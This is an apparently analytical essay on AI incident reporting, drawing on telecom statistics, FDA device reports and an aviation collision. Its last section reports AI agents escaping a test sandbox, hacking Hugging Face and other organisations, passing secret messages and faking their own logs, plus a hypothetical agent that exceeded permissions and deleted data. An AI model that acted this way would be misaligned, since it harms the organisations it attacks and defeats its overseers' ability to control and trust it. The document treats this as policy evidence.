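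The coin tosses also assume that the incidents are independent, which they often won't be. Larkfield's faulty monitor produced three incidents at three customers. If three of the eight incidents in the second year came from one flaw like this, and the regulator counted flaws instead of customers, the total would rise from 4 to 6. The chance of a result at least that lopsided is 38%.

### More reports of fewer incidents

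Larger numbers make luck a less likely explanation, but they don't help with under-reporting. Suppose companies become both safer and more honest:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 80 |
| Share that companies reported | 20% | 50% |
| Reports in the published total | 20 | 40 |

The total rose from 20 to 40 because reporting had changed, even though the number of incidents had fallen by a fifth. The coin-toss test would give that rise a chance of less than 1%, so a careful reader would decide that something real had changed, but the test would not show that the change was in reporting.

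Estimates of 4% for Danish hospital incidents and 91% for American wildlife strikes suggest that the share of incidents reported can differ far more than this between industries. To estimate the share for AI, a regulator needs a second source that doesn't depend on the first. Wei and Heim describe how this works for wildlife strikes. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that someone else had reported.

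Comparing customers' reports with developers' reports can help estimate what share of incidents developers report. Suppose customers report ten AI incidents each year, and the regulator finds that developers had already reported two of them in the first year and five in the second. This would suggest that developers' reporting rate had risen from 20% to 50%, and a reader could adjust the totals for that change. The estimate would probably be too high in both years, because a developer has more reason to report an incident that its customer has noticed. It would also be of little use for models used internally, because customers don't see their failures.

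### What a zero leaves open

Counts are least informative about the worst events. Suppose five developers operate for four years, or 20 developer-years, without a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of r per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−20r). This chance is 5% when r is about 0.15, so at 95% confidence the record is compatible with any rate up to that level. At that upper limit, the five developers together would have a catastrophe about every 16 months on average.

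The count of zero can't rule out a danger that high, though it doesn't show that the danger is that high. To bring the upper limit down to one catastrophe per 1,000 developer-years, the five companies would have to operate for about 600 years without one. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, but developers replace their models with more capable ones every few months.

### Dividing by the amount of use

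A developer-year is a crude measure of exposure because it gives a small company the same weight as a company with a thousand times as many customers. For agents, a regulator could use the number of sessions or hours of work instead. If reported incidents rise from 20 to 40 while agent use grows from 10 million hours to 40 million, the rate falls from two incidents per million hours to one, even though the count doubles.

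A company deciding whether to use an agent for another hour needs the incident rate, and a government planning for the damage needs the total count. The right denominator for the rate depends on the failure. Larkfield's monitor fails only in long sessions, so if customers mostly ran short jobs, dividing by all sessions would make the fault look rare. A freight company that ran jobs overnight would need the rate for long sessions.

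The measure of exposure can also be a trade secret. If the regulator published total agent hours for three developers, the second-largest could subtract its own hours and estimate the largest company's share of the market, as it did with incidents.

Even an accurate incident rate counts a deleted test file and a deleted hospital database equally. Readers also need to know how severe the incidents were and, to prevent similar ones, what caused them. Counting near misses helps because they usually outnumber harmful incidents, which makes real changes easier to distinguish from chance. But companies can more easily overlook or ignore near misses, so the share they report matters more.

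### Europe's telecom reports

The EU's cybersecurity agency has published anonymised totals of this kind since 2012. Telecom operators notify their national authority of significant incidents, and the authorities send summaries to the agency. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, give the figures for 188 incidents from more than 25 countries:

| Field | Figures for 2024 |
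|---|---|
| Type of incident | 178 outages, 1 near miss, 8 of four other types |
| Severity | 92 very large, 52 large, 44 minor |
| Root cause | 113 system failures, 35 human errors, 25 natural phenomena, 15 malicious actions |
| Technical cause | 41 cable cuts, 29 faulty software changes, 23 software bugs, and others |
| Service affected | Mobile telephony in 58% of incidents, mobile internet in 50% |
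| Equipment affected | Mobile base stations and controllers in 29%, switches and routers in 15% |
| Failure by a third party | 65 incidents |
| User hours lost (users affected multiplied by hours) | 1,743 million |

The types add up to 187, one short of the total. An incident can affect several services, so those percentages overlap. The reporting form also has a space for a short description, but the annual report doesn't include the descriptions.

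These figures are much more informative than a single total. Incidents rose 20.5%, from 156 in 2023 to 188 in 2024. If the rate did not change, the coin-toss test gives about a 5% chance of a rise at least that large, so luck is only just an unlikely explanation, even with nearly 200 incidents a year. Changes in the rules could also explain the rise. Naydenov and colleagues warn that most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which brings in incidents that nobody had to report before.

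Meanwhile, the number of user hours lost fell by more than half, from 3,906 million. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks have become more resilient, but the breakdown by cause makes this less convincing. Hours lost to system failures fell from 3,439 million to 548 million, while hours lost to the other three causes together rose from 467 million to 1,191 million. Faulty software changes alone accounted for 2,731 million of the hours lost in 2023, so most of the improvement may be due to the absence of a few very large outages. Readers can raise this doubt only because the agency published the causes as well as the total.

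The same report also contains an error in a total that readers can't correct without the underlying records. It gives the number of third-party failures in 2023 as 52 in one place and 38 in another, so the increase to 65 was either 25% or 71%.

The telecom report is a poor model for reporting near misses. It includes only one for 2024, probably because operators have to report only incidents with a significant impact. The agency, ENISA, includes more near misses in its online data, which cover many industries. In June 2026, the data for 2025 contained 857 significant incidents, 913 other incidents and 89 near misses.

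Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team criticizes these broader statistics more sharply in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026). He points out that malfunctions had dominated for years as a cause of incidents until malicious actions suddenly overtook them in 2025. He suspects that a new EU reporting law explains the change, but he can't check this from the published figures. Countries adopted the law at different times, and the agency doesn't break down causes by country or by whether reports were voluntary or compulsory.

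Lendl also worries that a small country with a low reporting threshold could outweigh several large ones that report little. He recommends scaling the number of reports by population and showing how it changed in the months after each country adopted the law. Until then, he doesn't consider the figures "fit for decision making". A federal AI regulator that combined reports collected under several state laws could have the same problem, though it would be milder if the laws used identical definitions.

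### The least an AI report should contain

If the State of California's first annual report contained only the number of critical safety incidents, a reader could not tell whether a low number meant that companies were safer, were luckier, or reported less honestly. An informative aggregated AI report would need at least the following fields, most of which also make companies easier to identify.

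| Field | Why readers need it | How it helps to identify a company |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds, with last year's count under any new ones | To separate changes in the rules from changes in the world | Hardly at all |
| Number of companies that had to report, and number that did | To know whom the total covers | If only one reported, its rivals know that the whole total is its own |
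| Incidents and near misses, counted separately | To see warnings as well as damage | Small counts are easier to match with news reports |
| Severity | To distinguish a deleted test file from a death | The press may already have covered the worst incident |
| Cause, and which safeguard failed | To prevent a repetition | A company may be the only one with that safeguard |
| Internal or customer use | To see failures that outsiders can't notice | Few companies may use such models internally |
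| Hours or sessions of use | To calculate a rate | Rivals can estimate the largest company's market share |
| Who discovered the incident, and an estimate of the share reported | To correct for under-reporting | A customer may recognise its own case |
| Number of separate flaws, and incidents also reported elsewhere | To avoid counting one problem several times | A flaw with many incidents suggests a company with many customers |

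The report should also include a range of uncertainty for each rate, which would reveal nothing more about any company. A rate of zero would then appear with the highest true rate consistent with the data.

Combining the fields is riskier than publishing them one at a time. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's statistics office, gives a hypothetical example of 100 mining companies split evenly between two regions. A table with 50 companies in each region identifies no company. If the office adds the type of mining, the table shows one uranium company in each region, and two companies that each thought they had no competitor learn about each other.

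Larkfield's incidents would become visible in the same way. The regulator in its country published 17 reports of agents exceeding their permissions, 6 of them with loss of data. Larkfield's faulty monitor was behind three of those six. Suppose the regulator adds two more details:

| Published figure | Incidents | Companies behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeded its permissions | 17 | 5 |
| It also caused loss of data | 6 | 3 |
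| The monitor also failed | 4 | 2 |
| The session also lasted more than an hour | 3 | 1 |

If the minimum were three companies, the regulator could publish the first two rows but not the last two, and the last row is the one that would prompt another developer to test its own monitor on long sessions. If the minimum were five, which Linehan and Dineen say is often cited for business statistics, the regulator could publish only the figure of 17.

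The EU's online incident data show how an extra field can reveal a source. Naydenov and colleagues explain that the public tool hides the country and the operator involved. But ENISA's data on cross-border incidents list the reporting country and the countries affected, including a single incident that Luxembourg reported as affecting Lithuania. The data don't include the company's name, but someone who knew which Luxembourg firms had customers in Lithuania might have only a short list to consider.

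A regulator can reduce the risk by publishing a separate table for each field instead of combining fields, and by grouping several years together for rare causes. It could give hours of use in broad bands, but the rates would then be equally broad. Statistical offices sometimes change counts slightly at random, but this works badly with small numbers, because changing each count by 2 could make a rise from 4 to 8 appear as 6 in both years. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, finds no minimum number of observations that avoids the trade-off, since a higher threshold reduces the risk of disclosure but makes the results less useful.

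The regulator can share some findings without giving a count. For example, it could advise every developer to test its monitor on sessions longer than an hour, without disclosing how many incidents prompted the advice or when they happened. Larkfield's competitors might still guess that somebody had made this mistake, but they could fix their own monitors without knowing who.

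## Whether regulators act on what the public cannot see

A regulator could advise every developer to test its monitor on long sessions only if someone on its staff had read the 17 reports, noticed the pattern and decided to act. Confidential reporting depends on people acting on what they receive, and sometimes they do. Recipients responded to most of NASA's early aviation alerts, for example. But American agencies have also left hazards in place for years despite having evidence of them, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did with surgical staplers and the FAA did with a helicopter route near Washington.

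### What surgeons could not look up

A surgical stapler cuts and seals tissue. If it fails to seal a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device failures, and found nothing about the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

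In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* reported that the FDA had let some manufacturers send reports of injuries and malfunctions to an internal database instead of describing each one in MAUDE, its public database. At least 1.1 million incidents had gone to the internal database since 2016. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions.

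The programme began as a way to reduce reviewers' work. Companies had started reporting more after Congress allowed criminal penalties for failing to report, and about 15 FDA reviewers were receiving thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, told KFF Health News that many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". He proposed that companies send a spreadsheet every three, six or twelve months, so that reviewers could look for new problems and sudden increases. Kessler recalled that the list of exempt devices was short and public at first. By 2019 the FDA would not give reporters a complete list.

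Manufacturers still had to report deaths publicly, and Medtronic, the leading stapler maker, had reported more than 250 to MAUDE for staplers or staples since 2001. A surgeon could therefore learn that these devices sometimes killed people, but not how often they misfired. Surgeons also couldn't compare brands fairly, because Medtronic had used the exemption while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not. A company that reported openly could look worse than one that didn't. A consultant to device companies said sales representatives could print out only the public reports and ignore the rest.

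Most readers of MAUDE had no reason to correct for the missing reports, because they didn't know any were missing. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme. Neither had the leading device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on medical technology.

The FDA had created other exemptions. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one public injury report and attach a private spreadsheet of injuries that patients had alleged in lawsuits. One spreadsheet contained 1,175 cases. Anyone who noticed the report could request the details, but the FDA might take two years to answer.

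Shuren defended the original programme as head of the FDA's device centre in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He wrote that it covered well-known risks, many of them already on the product's label, and left reviewers more time for new ones. This is a reasonable argument for using spreadsheets, since the thousandth report of the same fault may teach a reviewer very little. It is less convincing as a reason to hide the totals, because a surgeon who knows that staplers can jam still needs to know how often they do.

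### What the FDA did with the reports

At least one FDA official, S. Lori Brown, noticed the problem early. She found that stapler makers had filed more than 5,100 reports of malfunctions or injuries in the first 28 months of the exemption. She published the figure in a surgical journal in 2004 and described the 112 deaths in the public record from 1994 to 2001 as a "reason for concern".

Staplers nevertheless stayed in Class I, the FDA's lowest-risk category, along with tongue depressors and bandages. Manufacturers could therefore sell them to surgeons without first submitting anything to the FDA for review, and most malfunction reports went to the agency privately. Under the strong form of the claim, AI would be in a similar position, except that the public would at least see totals.

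However, secrecy cannot fully explain the delay, because the FDA could read the non-public reports and had plenty of evidence without them. Apart from the spreadsheets, it received more than 41,000 individual reports on surgical staplers and staples from January 2011 to March 2018, including 366 deaths and more than 9,000 serious injuries. When the agency included the non-public reports, its total for 2011 to 2018 more than doubled to nearly 110,000, according to KFF Health News.

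After the story appeared, the FDA told doctors that it had received many more malfunction reports than it had disclosed, and in May 2019 it asked an advisory panel whether to move staplers to a higher risk class. In June it cancelled the remaining 13 manufacturers' exemptions and released 20 years of data. In October 2021 the FDA's final order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), moved staplers for internal use to Class II.

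The timing suggests that publicity made a difference, but it probably wasn't the only cause. Shuren wrote that the FDA had been winding the programme down since 2017, when it began requiring a public "companion" report with the number of events in each quarterly summary. The agency said it had already been studying stapler reports. Publicity may have sped up decisions that some officials already favoured.

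The release also let outsiders check how well the FDA had supervised its programme. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, including more than 66,000 involving staplers. It also found 176 deaths, although the programme was meant to exclude all deaths except some involving certain heart valves. Of the 59 deaths that should have been excluded, only eight appeared to have a correction in a later summary.

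The FDA replied that it normally asked manufacturers about ineligible reports, had cancelled some exemptions over repeated errors, and sometimes required a public report as well. It added that the ineligible deaths made up only 0.001% of the reports. However, the programme's rules treated deaths as too serious to summarise.

Even after the release, the data were hard to use. Lenz (2019) explained in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency* that the data came only in compressed files, one for each year. They also left out patient outcomes, so readers could count leaking breast implants but could not tell how many women had fallen ill.

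### The summary reports that survive

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, most about malfunctions, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for people who work in regulation. It still lets manufacturers of eligible devices report malfunctions in quarterly summaries, as it has since 2018, but they must report each death and serious injury separately.

According to FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, the main difference from the old system is that a manufacturer files a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and type of problem, with the number of malfunctions, and the public can read it in MAUDE. The FDA expects this to reduce paperwork and make trends easier to see. It can still require individual reports where public health demands them, and it has made staplers ineligible for the program, according to FDA's *Safe Use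 of Surgical Staplers and Staples*.

Patient advocates have objected that the new summaries will be as hard to count as the old ones. A summary of 156 events appears in MAUDE as a single entry with a note giving the number, so anyone who overlooks the note would count one event. In 2019, FDA records showed that 87% of device types were eligible for the new summaries, so a great deal of information could end up in those notes.

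Still, the programme shows that a regulator can combine reports without making them anonymous. A regulator that copied the FDA would publish a quarterly figure for each model and type of failure, rather than the anonymised totals in the state AI laws. It might report, for example, six cases in which Larkfield's coding agent exceeded its permissions. A freight company could use that figure when choosing an agent. Larkfield would lose its anonymity, so this approach suits compulsory reports better than voluntary ones.

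### Close encounters near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which followed the Potomac River and passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a jet on that approach.

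The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued its final report on 17 February 2026, according to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026). A few days earlier the board's chairwoman had given Congress its full analysis. The investigators had found evidence of the danger in several collections of data, as Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, described:

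| Source | What it counted | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport | February 2020 to October 2024 | 18 a year |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to pilots to avoid another aircraft, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 a month |
| ARIA, an FAA system that flags risky events | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |
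| PDARS, an FAA system that uses radar data | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 66 a month |
| PDARS | The same, within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 a month |

The ARIA figure matches the total of 15,214 "close-proximity events" that the NTSB announced in March 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported 944,179 commercial operations at the airport in the same period, or about 62 for every close encounter. In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots coincidentally also filed 85 reports, which come from a separate source and cover a different period.

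The number of close encounters per month could be 5.6 or 390, depending on how close two aircraft had to be to count. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that its first estimates had conflicted with later ones and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Without one, the FAA could not easily tell whether Washington was worse than other airports or getting worse.

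Air traffic controllers also filed 520 safety reports related to the airport through their own voluntary programme between 2011 and August 2023, and told investigators they felt comfortable using it. NASA's reporting system received reports of close calls too. Several reports described problems that contributed to the crash, such as helicopters flying too high and one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes.

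The Army was an exception. Its brigade had filed no reports of near collisions around the airport, and it had no programme to analyse its helicopters' flight data. Price told the board that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once, which the Army did not know even though its pilots flew the route.

### Why the counts led to no change

The investigators focused more on what the FAA did with its data than on any lack of data. They concluded that the Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control for the FAA, had several opportunities to identify the risk of a collision but failed to recognise or reduce it.

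Some of the data had no regular reader. The FAA had not used PDARS to track close encounters. The ARIA measurements were available to ASIAS, a programme for sharing aviation safety data, but nobody there actively monitored them. When ARIA flagged individual events, staff mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. ARIA flagged 874 events around the airport from June 2022 to May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy noted that pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in those years, but the reviewers did not normally search voluntary reports.

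A flight can follow every rule and still be dangerous. At Washington, controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. If a pilot said he could see the airplane and the controller approved, the flight complied with the rules, even if the two aircraft then came very close. An AI regulator could likewise miss a danger if it checked only whether an incident broke the developer's published framework. Larkfield might have followed its framework while its monitor skipped the start of every long session.

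The people who could have used the data often couldn't see them. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports and collision alerts but had no access to the ARIA or PDARS measurements. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off alerts in airliners' cockpits, because helicopters without the same equipment received no alert. One operator changed its procedures when it learned that it was involved, but the FAA had no established process for telling the others.

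Controllers had even identified where the danger was. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. It made further proposals in later years, and members recalled hearing little about why managers had not adopted them. The group also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots", but the agency refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

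The NTSB therefore included in the probable cause the FAA's failure to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations. Confidential reporting had protected the controllers' reports but had not made managers act on them. The NTSB also found that some staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final.

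The agency restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. About six weeks later, on 14 March 2025, the agency removed the section of Route 4 from the charts, three days after the NTSB published an urgent recommendation. The near collision that prompted the controllers' first proposal had happened 12 years earlier.

### Whether publication would have helped

The investigators recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and create a public database of encounters and their locations. They did not claim the database would have prevented the crash, and nobody can know whether it would have. Airlines and pilots' unions might have pressed for a different route if they had seen a map showing hundreds of encounters a month. But the controllers already knew about the danger, and the FAA had rejected their advice.

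Readers needed to know where the encounters happened. NASA removes airport names from the pilot reports it publishes, which would make a pattern at one airport harder to find. A national total could have shown that close encounters were common, but not that many of them happened beside runway 33.

Publication has more effect when it reaches people who can act on it. A surgeon can choose another stapler, a helicopter operator can change its procedures, and a freight company can stop running an agent overnight. EPA's disputed evidence on press coverage of polluters also supports this. A number published without the product, place or company gives these people little to act on, though it might still help legislators set a regulator's budget.

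Public criticism doesn't always lead to better disclosure. In 2013, researchers at Johns Hopkins pointed out that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot was filing very few injury reports in the FDA's public database. Within months, according to KFF Health News, the FDA let the company file one public report and privately send the agency a spreadsheet of about 1,400 injuries that patients had alleged in lawsuits.

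Companies can also improve the figures published under their names without improving safety. If a regulator published the number of failures for each coding agent, Larkfield could lower its figure by counting three customers' losses as one flaw, or by turning away customers with difficult overnight jobs, even if its agent would have served them better than a competitor's. Worst of all, it could stop looking for failures, because a developer with a good monitor would seem less safe than one with no monitor that reported nothing.

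Separate measurements make this harder. Radar records when two aircraft come too close, whether or not either pilot reports it, so the investigators preferred such data. A regulator could compare a developer's reports with its customers' complaints and samples of its agents' logs. It could also publish hours of use next to each count.

The stapler and helicopter cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and accident investigators look closely at agencies after something has gone wrong, while an official who prevents an accident rarely makes the news. The cases are good evidence that an expert agency can hold the right information and fail to use it, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

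### What an AI regulator could do with its files

An AI regulator would start with fewer resources than either agency. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024. Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. Gailmard and colleagues describe the states as even more constrained, with few technical advisers. Budgets may have risen since then, but the companies have also grown a great deal.

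Under the state laws' narrow definitions, officials are more likely to receive a few reports they can't interpret than the thousands a month that the FDA received. To see why Larkfield's monitor failed, an official would need to know how agents store long sessions and what questions to ask. Wei and Heim consider the investigation and analysis of AI incidents still immature, so a regulator could not hire people with decades of experience in it. If legislators broadened the definitions to include near misses, the office would need a larger staff as well as a better-trained one.

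A regulator's powers may matter even more. The FDA could put surgical staplers in a stricter class, and the FAA could remove a helicopter route in weeks because it controlled the route. California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to compel an answer about an incident. Officials there could fully understand Larkfield's fault, phone the company and get no answers. They could pass the report to the attorney general, but Larkfield might not have broken the law.

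An AI regulator would be better placed than the FAA in one respect. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization was reviewing risks in traffic that it managed itself, so admitting the problem meant admitting its own mistake. In that role it was more like a developer reading its own logs than an outside regulator. A state agency has no models of its own to defend, although it may still hesitate to admit that it overlooked an earlier warning.

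Wei and Heim treat the response to a report as a separate part of a reporting system's design. The recipient can share the information, disclose it to the public, audit the company or take regulatory action. The three state laws give companies deadlines in days or hours, but an annual total would not show whether officials had done any of these things. A legislature could require the office to publish how many reports it had investigated, what warnings it had sent, and which staff proposals it had rejected and why. These disclosures would not identify Larkfield. A similar rule at the FAA would have forced managers to explain publicly why they were not moving Route 4.

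Someone outside the agency should check that account. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit how air traffic facilities manage and share safety data, and to publish the results. An inspector with access to an AI regulator's files could do the same without disclosing the reports. If the files showed that the office had known for a year about the weakness in Larkfield's monitor, the inspector could report, without naming the company, that officials had ignored a known weakness.

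The regulator should also tell the people involved in an incident while the evidence still exists. The NTSB recommended this after finding that a helicopter could be hard to identify months or years after it set off an alert. AI companies may delete logs much sooner. If the regulator learned that Larkfield's monitor had failed at one customer, it could ask Larkfield to warn its other two customers that day, so they could check their records without waiting for the annual report.

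## What the AI agent break-ins of 2026 showed about incident reporting

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and stopped an attack on its systems by AI agents, and announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, when the models escaped from the test environment. No law obliged OpenAI to tell the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack to the state either. The state's attorney general later sued the company, based partly on what it had published.

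### How the attack became public

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. In this account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation, then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them and that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack. The California Attorney General's Office says in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have become aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later.

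Both versions could describe the same conversation, and in both, Hugging Face noticed the attack first. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring can report an incident later, and one that never notices the incident won't report it at all.

Further details came out over the next six weeks. Hugging Face published a technical account in July, and Fortune (2026) quotes someone who worked on it as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In its August talk, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had worked together through a secret message board. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI also updated its earlier statements to add the limited use of four accounts on outside services and to say that its Astra model was not involved.

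On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the outside investigators could look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when OpenAI acknowledges it first detected irregular activity.

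The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. But nobody independent had checked whether that account was complete.

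### Whether California's law covered the attack

SB 53 lists four categories of critical safety incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared them with what was known in July and found that three clearly did not apply.

| Category | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, leading to death or injury | The agents broke into another company's systems and injured nobody |
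| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The damage was far below the threshold of $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but the agents injured nobody |
| Deception of the developer, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The harm to Hugging Face's customers was small. According to an account in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets, apparently connected to the test they were taking, and some search query records.

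An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says that legislators responded to the bill's opponents by limiting some incident categories to events that result in harm. The analysis doesn't name the categories, but loss of control is probably one of them.

Another amendment removed a requirement that developers publish their risk assessments of models in internal use. The final law lets them send summaries to the state in confidence instead. The public therefore lost information about models like the internal research model that was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

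The argument about the fourth category is more evenly balanced. The law excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording fits Arnold and Llerena's reading better. They point out that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on a set task and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

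They were less sure about deception, because it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, the investigators' August report found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception easier to argue, though a court would still have to decide whether the agents did it to get around OpenAI's controls.

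The final condition, that the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought that an attack with little financial damage and no injuries fell far short of a catastrophe. A lawyer could answer that the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as sources of catastrophic risk, and the agents had done something close to both.

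The state disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". In a later statement to Mission Local, the office said the law was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

Snow testified 16 days before the investigators published their findings about the faked logs. Officials may have known more than the public did, but they had received no mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law is circular, because a developer has to report an incident only if it involved deception or greater risk, but an official often needs a detailed report to judge whether it did.

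California's first annual total, due on 1 January 2027, will omit the best-known AI incident of the period it covers unless officials change their view. If they do, the report will add one anonymous incident to the total more than five months after Hugging Face announced it, when anonymity would serve little purpose.

### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

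This definition does not require an injury, so it would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover what Larkfield's coding agent did, because the agent deleted the freight company's records but did not reveal them to anyone. It also would not clearly cover agents that break into their own developer's systems, as the state says OpenAI's did. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of unexpected events, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security. They argue that states can cover many more events by asking for short reports on most of them and demanding reports only on serious ones.

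The request was also more about monitoring than reporting. Monitoring would have helped in July, when the victim found the attack before the company did. But a monitoring duty alone would not give the state or the public any new information.

OpenAI had opposed California's first frontier AI bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, so some people doubted its motives. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. Kimura also accepts that more capable models may need these safeguards, and a legislature could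 limit the duties to companies with the most capable models.

OpenAI made its request with only days left in California's legislative session, and Politico reported that there might not be time to pass the changes. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a simpler measure, a legal requirement that AI companies disclose hacks by their agents.

### How long other break-ins stayed private

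Other incidents took longer to become public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least one breach therefore stayed private for about three months, though Anthropic may not have known about it for some of that time. It found a fourth incident only later.

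Mission Local also mentions that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. Reuters revealed the hijacking around September. SB 53 didn't cover it or the breaches at Anthropic.

These delays matter most to the organisations that the agents broke into. Hugging Face's security staff spotted the attack, but the owner of a small website might not. SB 53 contains no general duty to warn the victim, so even when a developer must report an incident to the state, it may not have to tell the people who need to change their passwords. The SAFE draft is better because its members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible.

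It is also hard to tell whether the laboratories that disclosed no containment failures had any. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and warned that the others might have had some too. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

### The count of more than 80

The attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. No court has tested this allegation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied stonewalling the state and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The parts of OpenAI's reply that Myrow and other news outlets quoted did not address the alleged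 number.

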